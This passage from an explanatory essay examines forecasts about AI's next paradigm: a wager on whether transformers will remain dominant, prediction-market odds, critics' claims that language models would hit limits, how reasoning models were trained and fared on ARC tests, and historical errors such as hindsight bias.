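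The question may not matter when the wager comes due, because closed models lead most benchmarks, ahead of K3 and its successor. Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose the architectures of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or of their newer models. MIT Technology Review reported in 2026 that every major language model used transformers, which favours Frankle, but outsiders cannot check how many layers of a closed model use full attention.

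### How forecasters judged the bet

Forecasts on two sites, Metaculus and Manifold, differ greatly on almost the same question. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities, and the site shows a median weighted toward recent forecasts. On Manifold, people trade shares with play money, and the price serves as the probability. The Metaculus question (2024), by users will_aldred and elifland, is whether transformers will lead on most language benchmarks when the bet falls due.

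| Site | Date | Chance that transformers lead | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 90% | 16 |
| Metaculus | Later | 98% | 20 |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 64% | 129 |

Metaculus's last figure gives Rush a 1 in 50 chance, while Manifold's gives him better than 1 in 3.

The wording of the questions should have the opposite effect and give Manifold the higher number, because its "Transformer-like model" is an easier condition to meet than Metaculus's "transformer models". But Manifold's market copies a private bet, so traders also have to guess how Frankle and Rush will interpret it. In the comments, traders ask about mixtures of experts and about Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers.

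If traders thought a replacement was equally likely in each remaining month, a price of 56 percent in August 2025, with 16.5 months left, should have risen to 74 percent by April 2026, with 8.5 months left. It rose only to 64 percent. Doubt about what counts as a transformer could explain the shortfall, because that doubt would not shrink as the date approached. Lack of interest could explain it equally well, since the market gained only three traders in those eight months.

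Small numbers are a bigger problem for Metaculus. Seven new forecasters joining the original 13 could raise the median a great deal even if nobody changed their mind. The question has also had little attention: its list of key factors still includes PaLM, a Google model from 2022, as a leader, and marks every factor as making the transformer's survival more likely, even the quadratic cost of attention. But a related question with more participants gives some support to the high figure. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) asked about December 2025 and stood at 94 percent with 66 forecasters. The word "derived" made that question's condition easier to meet, and its deadline came 13 months earlier.

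Two smaller markets show how much such prices can vary. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, on whether that model will have a transformer-like architecture, stood at 63 percent with 10 traders. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 15 percent with 6 traders, which implies an 85 percent chance that transformers stay dominant. The 22-point difference may partly reflect wording, because the most capable model could use a new architecture before most of the field does. With so few traders, it could also be chance.

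For Rush to win now, he and Frankle would have to agree that a model like K3 is not Transformer-like, and the models leading most benchmarks would have to turn out to have a similar design. If these conditions were independent and each had a 60 percent chance, Rush's chance would be 36 percent, the figure Manifold implied in April. Both 60 percent estimates look much too high, given how Rush has read the terms so far and how little evidence there is about the closed models. Chances of 30 and 10 percent are guesses but easier to defend, and they would give him a 3 percent chance of winning, close to the Metaculus forecast.

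## Forecasts since 2022 that language models would soon reach their limit

After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the debate over deep learning's future centered largely on language models. Four prominent researchers predicted that these models would fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn to do anything a person can. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun did so in 2022, François Chollet in 2024 and Richard Sutton in 2025.

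Some critics named tasks they expected language models to fail at, and models have since done several of them. The biggest change came in late 2024, when developers began training existing transformers to reason through problems with checkable answers. But the critics also believed that a better approach exists, and the success of language models does not refute that. By 2026, several people who had helped build these models were looking for a successor themselves.

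### Marcus and the wall

In March 2022 Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He began by saying that AI had gone "from fad to fad decade by decade", a history much like the list in Hao's article.

Marcus argued that deep learning recognises patterns, so it works only when a new case resembles its training examples. A Tesla in self-driving mode, for example, did not recognise a person standing in the road with a stop sign. When GPT-3 was given a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, it continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying. Rules that use symbols don't have this weakness. The rule *x* = *y* + 2 works for any *y*, including numbers the program has never processed.

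Marcus's best evidence was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that creates a new dungeon each time, so players cannot memorise it. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one. He wanted neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols.

Marcus wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and that larger models were improving less in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, but he gave no date or score that would prove him wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. By June 2024, leading models scored about 95 percent on the GSM8K school mathematics test, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet*.

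Diminishing returns did appear later, in pre-training, the stage when a model learns to predict text. Dubach reports that OpenAI's very expensive Orion model matched GPT-4 after 20 percent of its training and gained much less from the rest. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper and co-founder of OpenAI, said that "pre-training as we know it will end", because there is only one internet to learn from. Marcus was right that the returns from this kind of scaling would shrink, but by then developers had found another way to improve the models.

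Marcus has not changed his mind. In 2024 he wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he "would absolutely raise the same concerns". He later told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay was about "why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". That fairly describes much of the essay, but it is a weaker claim than the title. Models could improve enormously and still fall short of AGI, but progress should have slowed sharply if deep learning had hit a wall.

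### LeCun and the limits of text

LeCun objected that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that when someone pushes a table, the objects on it move too, and that no text explains this because it is obvious. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could answer questions about such cases. LeCun's example was about what a model could learn by reading, though he could still say that describing a moving table is different from predicting its motion from sight.

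In talks from 2023, he added a mathematical argument. Language models write one token at a time. If each token independently has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1 percent, that probability is 37 percent for 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but reasoning models often go back and correct errors, and they can reach correct answers after many thousands of tokens.

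LeCun proposed a successor to language models in a June 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In his design, one network turns camera input into an abstract description, and another predicts how that description will change after an action. Predicting the description is easier than predicting every pixel because the system can ignore details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. The system plans by testing actions in this "world model" and choosing those with the best predicted results.

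This would change what networks learn to predict, but it might not require a new architecture. LeCun's group at Meta built a system of this kind, V-JEPA 2, which uses transformers to process video.

LeCun made his most testable forecast at Davos in January 2025, when he said that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use" today's language models, at least as the central part of an AI system. The wording is close to Vapnik's in the 1995 bet that LeCun witnessed, and again a few sensible users would be enough to prove it wrong in January 2030. Reasoning models have not changed his view. In March 2025 he said he was no longer very interested in language models, and that machines should reason with abstract descriptions instead of words.

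### Chollet's test

Chollet made the clearest prediction. In 2019 he had published ARC, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and impossible to memorise. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that links each pair and apply it to a new grid. In a simple made-up example, the second grid in each pair is the mirror image of the first. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched a contest with more than $1 million in prizes. The best AI system had reached 34 percent, while most people could solve 84 percent, according to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*.

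Chollet told Patel that a language model stores many small programs, which it can reuse, but cannot invent new ones. His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed with nine. Someone who knew the general method would find all of these shifts equally easy.

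Patel asked whether the biggest model might reach 80 percent on ARC within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical", and added that success would mean less if a developer had trained the model on millions of similar puzzles. He would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of them adapting to something truly new.

Chollet's preferred successor was program search, in which a computer tries combinations of basic operations until it finds a program that fits the examples. This can work from one or two examples, but the number of possible programs becomes unmanageable as they get longer. With 20 possible operations at each step, there are about 10 trillion ten-step programs. Chollet wanted a neural network to suggest the most promising operations at each step. If it could narrow each choice to three, only 59,049 programs would remain.

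Patel said his more optimistic friends expected a different solution within a couple of years, in which developers would use reinforcement learning to reward a language model for reasoning that ended in a correct answer. Chollet thought getting machines to reason deliberately was "the very hard and unobvious part". Three months later, OpenAI released o1, which was trained in much the way Patel's friends had described.

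### How reasoning models learn

OpenAI did not publish its full method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar one in its January 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*. To train a model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a transformer that had already learned to predict text. Leaving out some details, the training went like this:

1. Give the model a problem with a checkable answer, for example in mathematics or programming.
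2. Have it write 16 solutions, including its reasoning. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. Check the answers automatically, and give each correct solution a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0.
4. Compare each reward with the average for the group. Then adjust the weights to make the tokens in the better solutions more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.
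5. Repeat with other problems.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is 0.433. Each correct solution gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. These scores set the direction and strength of the adjustment. If double-checking leads to more correct answers, the model learns to double-check without anyone having to show it how to reason.

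When all 16 solutions are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would find a correct solution for only 1.6 percent of problems, compared with 81 percent for a model that succeeds once in ten. The method therefore needs a model that pre-training has already made fairly good, which helps explain why it became so effective only after years of scaling.

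During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent with no change to its architecture. OpenAI reported a similar difference between GPT-4o (12 percent) and o1 (74 percent).

Writing out the reasoning also gives a transformer more computation. Rohan Anil, who helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini models, explains this in Sina's *After leaving OpenAI and Google, two model leaders take on the next architecture* (2026). A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually between a few dozen and about a hundred, which limits how many consecutive steps it can perform before producing a token. Each new token allows another pass through the layers, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform a million layer steps. Anil considers writing out the reasoning a patch for a weakness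 of the architecture, because producing tokens one by one is slow and expensive.

### What happened on ARC

Chollet's prediction failed within six months. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 75.7 percent within the contest organisers' $10,000 computing limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public practice puzzles, so this was arguably not the pure test Chollet wanted. But he accepted the result as important evidence of the kind he had asked for, and said the model had "novel task adaptation ability never seen before" in the GPT family. Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

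Chollet also wrote that o3 was not AGI, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. He argued that people would know AGI had arrived when they could no longer create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He was already preparing a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, and early data suggested that o3 might score below 30 percent on it, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*. This forecast was correct, since o3 scored only 3 percent, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

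In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still described the reasoning of leading models as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning they reasoned well only about subjects their training had covered. A third test, ARC-AGI-3, followed in March. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must work out the goal by exploring and then reach it. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that leading models scored under 1 percent at launch.

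| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | | |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7–87.5% | | |
| 2025 | o3 | | 3% | |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | | 0.43% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
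| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 score comes from ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*, and the later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The third test went from nearly unsolved to nearly perfect in less than six months.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on what a model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and up to 99.9 percent when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. When it kept its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after a model could finish the games.

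ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of real life. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation Built a Game Studio* reports that ARC Prize staff had said before anyone solved ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. This is a reasonable way to use a test, but it means that ARC can only show what models lack. Three times the organisers have found a weakness that developers then largely removed.

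OpenAI keeps its recent designs secret, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the latest improvement came from training. There is much better evidence that the first reasoning models needed no new architecture, because DeepSeek published its design.

### Sutton and learning from experience

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, discussed language models with Patel in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. According to its subtitle, he considers them "a dead end". Reinforcement learning had produced the first reasoning models a year earlier.

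Sutton argued that language models learn what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen when it acts. In his view, predicting the next token is not a real goal, because it changes nothing in the world. An agent with a goal can tell whether an action was good and can keep learning from the results for as long as it runs. A language model's weights stay the same after release, whatever happens in its conversations.

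Patel pointed out that models trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they apparently had the goal of solving problems. Sutton agreed that a model could have the goal of finding a proof. But he considered mathematics a special case, because its rules are known in advance, whereas an agent has to discover how the physical world works.

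Results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against the broader version of Sutton's argument. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of the games by acting, without being given them, then wrote them down in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. However, the games are far simpler than the physical world. Sutton's point about lifelong learning also still holds, because Astra kept what it learned in notes and stored reasoning, and its weights did not change.

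Sutton expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, but he gave Patel no date. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed discussed their new company, Oak Lab, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" that accounted for perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

The obstacle to lifelong learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which changing a network's weights to fit one new example can damage what it has already learned. Sutton wants to give each weight its own learning speed, which the network would also learn. Most weights would barely change, which would protect earlier learning. The network would also regularly add units with random weights to stay able to learn new things. He hopes this will produce much better continual learning within the next couple of years.

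### Who gets the credit

Reasoning models improved on the tasks critics had picked out, but the two sides disagree about why. Marcus has said that systems with reasoning steps and tools "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", according to You On AI's *Gary Marcus*. A model that writes a Python program to do a calculation combines a neural network with a symbolic tool, as he recommended. Those who credit scaling reply that the model is still a large transformer and learned to write the program from data.

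Marcus's 2022 essay defined hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems very broadly. He counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it used tree search, an idea from the 1950s, and AlphaFold 2 because it represented molecules in a structured way. He also wrote that embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a neural network, "look remarkably like symbols". If using embeddings is enough to make a system a hybrid, then GPT-3, his main example of what was going wrong, was also a hybrid.

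The word "scaling" can be used just as loosely. The scaling laws Marcus criticised covered only larger models and more training text. Rewarding correct reasoning is a different way of training, and letting a model think for longer adds computation after training. Someone who calls all of this scaling can attribute almost any improvement that uses more computing power to scaling.

Chollet's alternative, program search, has the same problem. He speculated in December 2024 that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, which would make it a form of program search. OpenAI's researchers described o3 as a language model trained with more reinforcement learning. Both could be true if the training taught the model to try different approaches in its written reasoning.

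GPT-6 Astra apparently did not need separate symbolic tools for the ARC-AGI-3 games, since it scored 99.9 percent in a set-up where it could not run code. But it wrote its notes in something close to algebra. That supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful in new situations, and counts against his expectation that developers would have to build them in.

### The AAAI survey

Many other researchers shared the critics' doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76 percent of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

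The survey question was about reaching AGI and had no deadline, although people often cite this result as evidence that language models are near their limit. Someone could expect ten more years of rapid progress and still answer "very unlikely". The phrase "current AI approaches" is also unclear. Reasoning models had been available for only six months when the report came out, and respondents may have disagreed about whether these models counted as current. The survey also did not use a random sample of the field.

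### The search for a successor in 2026

A method can make steady progress even when a better one is possible. Google's LSTM translation system was a big improvement in 2016, and the transformer beat it a year later. Similarly, the ARC results are strong evidence against an early limit to language models, but weak evidence about whether another approach could do better.

Some people at the companies with the best language models hold both views. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to lead its architecture research in June, according to Huxiu's *The father of the transformer leaves Google* (2026). This was months after Sam Altman made his bet on another gain as large as the transformer's over the LSTM. Less than two years before the hire, Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back from his own start-up. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's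 rival Anthropic, said in March that "we don't see a wall", as Dubach reports. Amodei could be right even if Shazeer finds a better architecture.

Jerry Tworek's change of mind is more surprising, because he worked on large-scale reinforcement learning at OpenAI and thought in 2024 that it might lead to AGI in 2025. He told an interviewer that models got better at the tasks researchers defined, but that the gains did not fully carry over to the vaguer problems of real users. He and Anil founded Core Automation to build models that keep learning after release. Sina's *Has the transformer reached its ceiling?* (2026) reports them saying that the transformer has reached its end. The longer account of their views is milder and allows the next architecture to keep part of the transformer, as long as it fixes what the transformer cannot do.

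The table lists some of the main projects. The Shanghai researchers report that a 35-billion-weight model using their design, Mobius, runs almost four times as efficiently as a transformer without losing accuracy. The start-up Pathway says its model costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. Pathway tested the model on the original ARC puzzles, which the best language models had nearly solved by then.

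| Who | What they want to add or change |
|---|---|
| LeCun, at Advanced Machine Intelligence, which he founded after leaving Meta | World models that predict the results of actions |
| Tworek and Anil, at Core Automation | Learning after release, and more computation before each token |
| Sutton and Javed, at Oak Lab | Continual learning from an agent's own experience |
| Chollet, at Ndea | Program search guided by neural networks |
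| Shanghai AI Laboratory | One store of knowledge that all layers can use |
| Pathway | Reasoning that is not written in words |

These projects are evidence that well-informed people consider a successor possible. They are weaker evidence that one is near, since founders need investors, and a laboratory can be worth funding even if its chance of a very large success is small. Language models could also absorb several of the ideas rather than be replaced by them. Javed thinks developers could use Oak Lab's methods to train a new foundation model from scratch, but could not simply add them to an existing one.

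Javed also expects results to get worse before they get better, and thinks that large companies are too committed to their products to accept this. That may be true, but the same argument could be used to defend a method that never catches up. Oak Lab would strengthen its case by publishing results at several sizes.

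## What the cases share, and how other histories of AI compare

Forecasts of AI's next paradigm and popular accounts of earlier ones have gone wrong in a few recurring ways. The table lists seven cases and the main error in each.

| Case | What people predicted or later told | What happened | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Perceptrons*, 1969 | One book ended research on neural networks | Two of the three main American groups had moved on by about 1966, after failing to train a second layer | Crediting one cause |
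| Fifth Generation project, 1982 | Parallel machines that reason by logic would lead the next era of computing | Few people adopted them, and the standard history rarely mentions them | Remembering only the shifts that happened |
| Jackel and Vapnik's second bet, 1995 | By 2005, no sensible person would use neural networks like those of 1995 | Banks were still using them, and more data and faster computers later made neural networks dominant | Watching the design when data and computing power changed |
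| AlexNet and the transformer, 2012 and 2017 | Two new designs caused sudden breakthroughs | AlexNet also needed a large dataset and graphics chips, and much of the transformer's advantage appeared only at larger scale | Crediting one cause |
| MIT Technology Review's forecast, 2019 | Deep learning's decade was ending, like those of earlier techniques | Deep learning expanded | Reading a regular rhythm into a few events |
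| Frankle and Rush's wager, 2022 | Rush bet that the transformer would lose its lead by 2027 | Some leading open models adopted linear attention but kept most of the transformer | Expecting replacement where absorption occurred |
| Critics of language models, since 2022 | Language models would soon reach their limit | Training for reasoning greatly improved existing transformers | Watching the design when training changed |

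### Five errors

A history that includes only successful shifts makes the next challenger look stronger than it is. Besides the Fifth Generation project, it leaves out artificial life, Hinton's capsule networks and RetNet, all of which had serious supporters. New Savanna's *On the relevance of intellectual history for understanding present events (AI)* (2026) quotes neuroscientist Jim Olds, who says that forgetting also leaves people unable to tell which methods researchers gave up because they were wrong and which because they were too expensive at the time. Expense was part of the reason researchers gave up neural networks in the 1990s.

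People also tend to forget results that favour neither side. New Savanna gives the example of a 1975 paper by Miriam Yevick, which found that neural networks were better for visual objects with complex shapes and symbolic methods were better for objects with simple shapes. The paper belonged to neither AI nor cognitive science, and few people remember it.

Crediting one cause makes a shift look easier to predict or repeat. One way to test a proposed cause is to imagine history without it. Without *Perceptrons*, Widrow and the SRI group would still have moved to other work, because they had done so before the book appeared. AlexNet would have been impractical without graphics chips or without ImageNet, so a forecaster in 2010 who followed only network designs would have missed most of what was about to change.

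AI has had too few paradigm shifts to establish a rhythm. Three shifts have only two gaps between them, and two gaps can easily be similar by chance. Forecasters also choose which events to count. The 2026 blog post, for example, includes a product launch in its three-year cycle of architectures. The Japanese planners had a numbered series of computer generations, which made a fifth seem due, although they meant it to be a different kind of change from the first four.

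The leading approach often absorbs its successful rivals. Kimi K3 combines the transformer's attention with a running memory, language models use symbolic tools such as Python, and reinforcement learning has become a way to train transformers. Someone who expects the leading approach to be replaced will misread each advance by a rival as a sign that this is about to happen. The opposite mistake is to conclude that little has changed because the leading approach has kept its name.

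People may focus too much on architecture because it is easy to follow. A new architecture has a name, a diagram and usually a paper, while companies often keep their data and training methods secret. The estimates of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM suggest that architecture matters a great deal, but the Chinchilla rule and training for reasoning both made transformers much better without changing their basic design.

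These errors are easy to spot now that most of the outcomes are known. Each forecast rested on reasonable arguments that look weaker in hindsight.

### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

Psychologists call this effect hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel descriptions, about 150 words long, of unfamiliar events such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a sentence reporting a different outcome as true, so three of them received false information.

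Students who weren't told the outcome gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of victory on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2 percent. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate of their chances from 21.3 to 38.4 percent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four events, which allowed 24 comparisons. In all 24, people who read that an outcome had happened considered it more likely than those who weren't told the outcome, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

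The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence, the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. One set of students rated this sentence's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they had read that the British won, and 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. This resembles Kuhn's complaint about textbooks.

Asking people to ignore the outcome helped very little. Fischhoff told 80 more students an outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still gave it 9.2 points more than students who had not been told it. In another experiment, 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not.

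Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online database of replications, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Both failures also studied symptoms of depression, and they may overlap. A Brazilian replication with 431 participants found no difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. The exact size of the effect in Fischhoff's original design is therefore uncertain.

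Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth ran another study that is closer to how people remember AI forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Up to six months later, the same people tried to recall their estimates. If they believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

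Nils Nilsson's recollection of his views in the 1960s may be an example of hindsight bias. Written forecasts, like the 1995 bets, provide some protection against it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the danger, in the extreme, as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

### How hard it is to recognise history as it happens

If the winner only looks obvious afterwards, people at the time should have had trouble identifying it. American diplomatic cables provide a large test of this. The State Department's archive for 1973 to 1979 contains 1.95 million cables, from which government historians later chose 1,723, or about one in 1,100, for the official published record of American foreign policy.

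The senders had marked the cables for secrecy, urgency and the attention of senior officials. Combining 22 such details gives a rough score for how important each cable seemed at the time. The score worked fairly well at separating cables that historians later chose from those they rejected when a sample had equal numbers of each, but it did much worse on the full archive. For 1979, the best cut-off selected 770 cables, including only 17 of the 168 that historians had chosen.

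A machine-learning model did somewhat better. It learned from the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978 and could also use the subject and text of each cable. Of the 200 cables it selected for 1979, 27 were in the published record. Nearly half of the 173 wrong picks were about the same subjects as the correct ones, so counting exact matches may understate how well it found important events. But it gave one of its lowest scores to a cable that historians later considered important. The cable was about a policy against hiring gay people and looked like routine administration.

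The diplomats' markings were mainly instructions for handling messages, so they are an imperfect record of what the senders thought would matter historically. Still, the results show how much the number of candidates matters. Someone who compared the transformer paper with one average paper from 2017 might well have picked it as the more important, but finding it among the year's thousands of AI papers would have been much harder.

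### Four other histories and what they would have predicted

A forecaster who distrusts the standard history of AI could instead use a history of a brand, of a continuous line of technical ideas, of shared tests, or of growing computing power. The table shows what a forecaster would most naturally have predicted from each version. These predictions were reconstructed with the outcome known, so they probably look better than forecasts written at the time would have.

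| History | In 1995 | In 2012 | In 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brand whose contents change | Successful work will avoid the tarnished name "AI" | Neural networks will succeed under newer names, such as "deep learning" | People will use "AI" for whatever works next |
| A continuous technical lineage | Neural networks will improve through methods that already exist | The next leading design will recombine known parts | The transformer's successor will be a close relative |
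| Shared benchmarks | Several methods will coexist while their scores are similar | Researchers will quickly adopt whatever wins ImageNet | Most researchers will keep improving deep learning |
| Computing power | Programs that learn will overtake hand-written rules | Larger networks with more data will keep improving | Deep learning will advance as long as computing budgets grow |

### A brand whose contents change

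John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, later wrote that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. He wanted neither to follow nor to argue with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who dominated that older field. Haigh argues that since then, whether people called work AI has depended more on who did it and who funded it than on its technical content. This view would have rightly encouraged a forecaster in 1995 to look for progress in work that was not called AI.

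The brand history was a worse guide to the name's own future. Haigh's column *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that the computer industry usually prefers new names. "Electronic data processing" gave way to "management information systems" and later "knowledge management". On that pattern, developers of neural networks should have kept the name "deep learning" in the 2010s. Instead, they revived "artificial intelligence", a name associated with decades of disappointment. Haigh attributes this to science fiction, which had made the name familiar to the public. This is plausible, but science fiction was also popular when the name fell out of favour.

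Knowing that a name attracts hype also does not show what the technology can do. Haigh tested ChatGPT on a well-known puzzle in which a contestant chooses one of three doors and can then switch. He wrote six versions, each with a word or two changed so that switching no longer helped, and ChatGPT still recommended switching every time. He concluded that its reasoning was fake. His test exposed a weakness, but it was a poor guide to later models, which were much better at unfamiliar problems.

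### A continuous technical lineage

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) emphasises continuity. It starts in 1676 with the chain rule, the rule of calculus that back-propagation depends on. Schmidhuber counts linear regression, from around 1800, as an early neural network, and credits Ivakhnenko and Lapa with the first working deep learning in 1965.

This version usefully corrects the idea that neural networks vanished and returned. It would have given a forecaster in 1995 good reason to keep following them. It would also have correctly led a forecaster in 2012 to expect the next major design to reuse existing parts, as the transformer did with attention. Kimi K3, which mixes attention with an LSTM-like memory, fits the prediction for 2019.

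But failed designs have predecessors too. In 2017, a historian could have traced a credible line of descent from convolutional networks to capsule networks, which also learned by back-propagation. That history would not have shown that transformers would be more successful. Fischhoff compares reasoning backwards from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which can hide the places where someone coming from the entrance would get lost.

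Schmidhuber also has a personal stake in how people assign credit, because he developed some of the ideas in his history, including the "fast weights" related to linear attention. Even if he assigns credit correctly, an idea's age is a poor guide to when it will become useful. AlexNet's basic design was more than 20 years old when the network won the ImageNet contest.

### A field reshaped by shared tests

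*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) puts the turning point in the late 1980s, when DARPA began to judge research through benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a task, a dataset and a score. In 1985, Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed that research groups compete for funding by running their programs on data they had not seen. They would also have to share their methods.

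The first contest, in 1987, was between a rule-based speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon and a hidden Markov model from BBN Technologies. Unexpectedly, BBN's model transcribed slightly more words correctly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively. The contests let researchers compare methods without first agreeing on what intelligence was.

According to Koch and Peterson, several kinds of machine learning coexisted in the 1990s and 2000s because their benchmark scores were fairly close. After 2012, deep learning consistently scored highest. The safest way to publish a new record was to make a small improvement to the current leader, so work on other approaches declined. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture".

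Koch and Peterson checked this account against 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. Like Hao, they compared five approaches over almost the same period, but their sample included the main conferences on machine learning, vision and language, while Hao's came from one section of arXiv. Publications on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while those on the other methods stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson saw the field narrowing, whereas Hao thought another change might be near. Koch and Peterson had the advantage of knowing by 2024 that deep learning had kept its lead.

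Benchmarks explain how quickly a change spreads better than they explain where it starts. IBM's statistical speech recogniser was working before DARPA's contests began. A record score does not always make a change spread quickly. A convolutional network set a record for handwritten digits in 2003, but most researchers did not return to neural networks until after 2012. Koch and Peterson also repeat a simplified story when they describe neural networks as "dead for decades" after *Perceptrons*.

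Their account of the monoculture may underestimate how willing companies are to change a successful design. They quote an Apple scientist who calls adding data and computation "the path of least resistance". That described much of the period up to 2021 well. But Moonshot has since replaced most of the full-attention layers in a very large model because this made long texts cheaper to process, a saving that accuracy benchmarks do not measure.

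Koch and Peterson also describe a change in how researchers present results. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Later papers mostly gave only a table of final scores. A learning curve can show that the second-place method improves faster with more data. Without the curve, it is harder to notice a method that will win at a larger scale.

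### Moravec's forecasts from computing power

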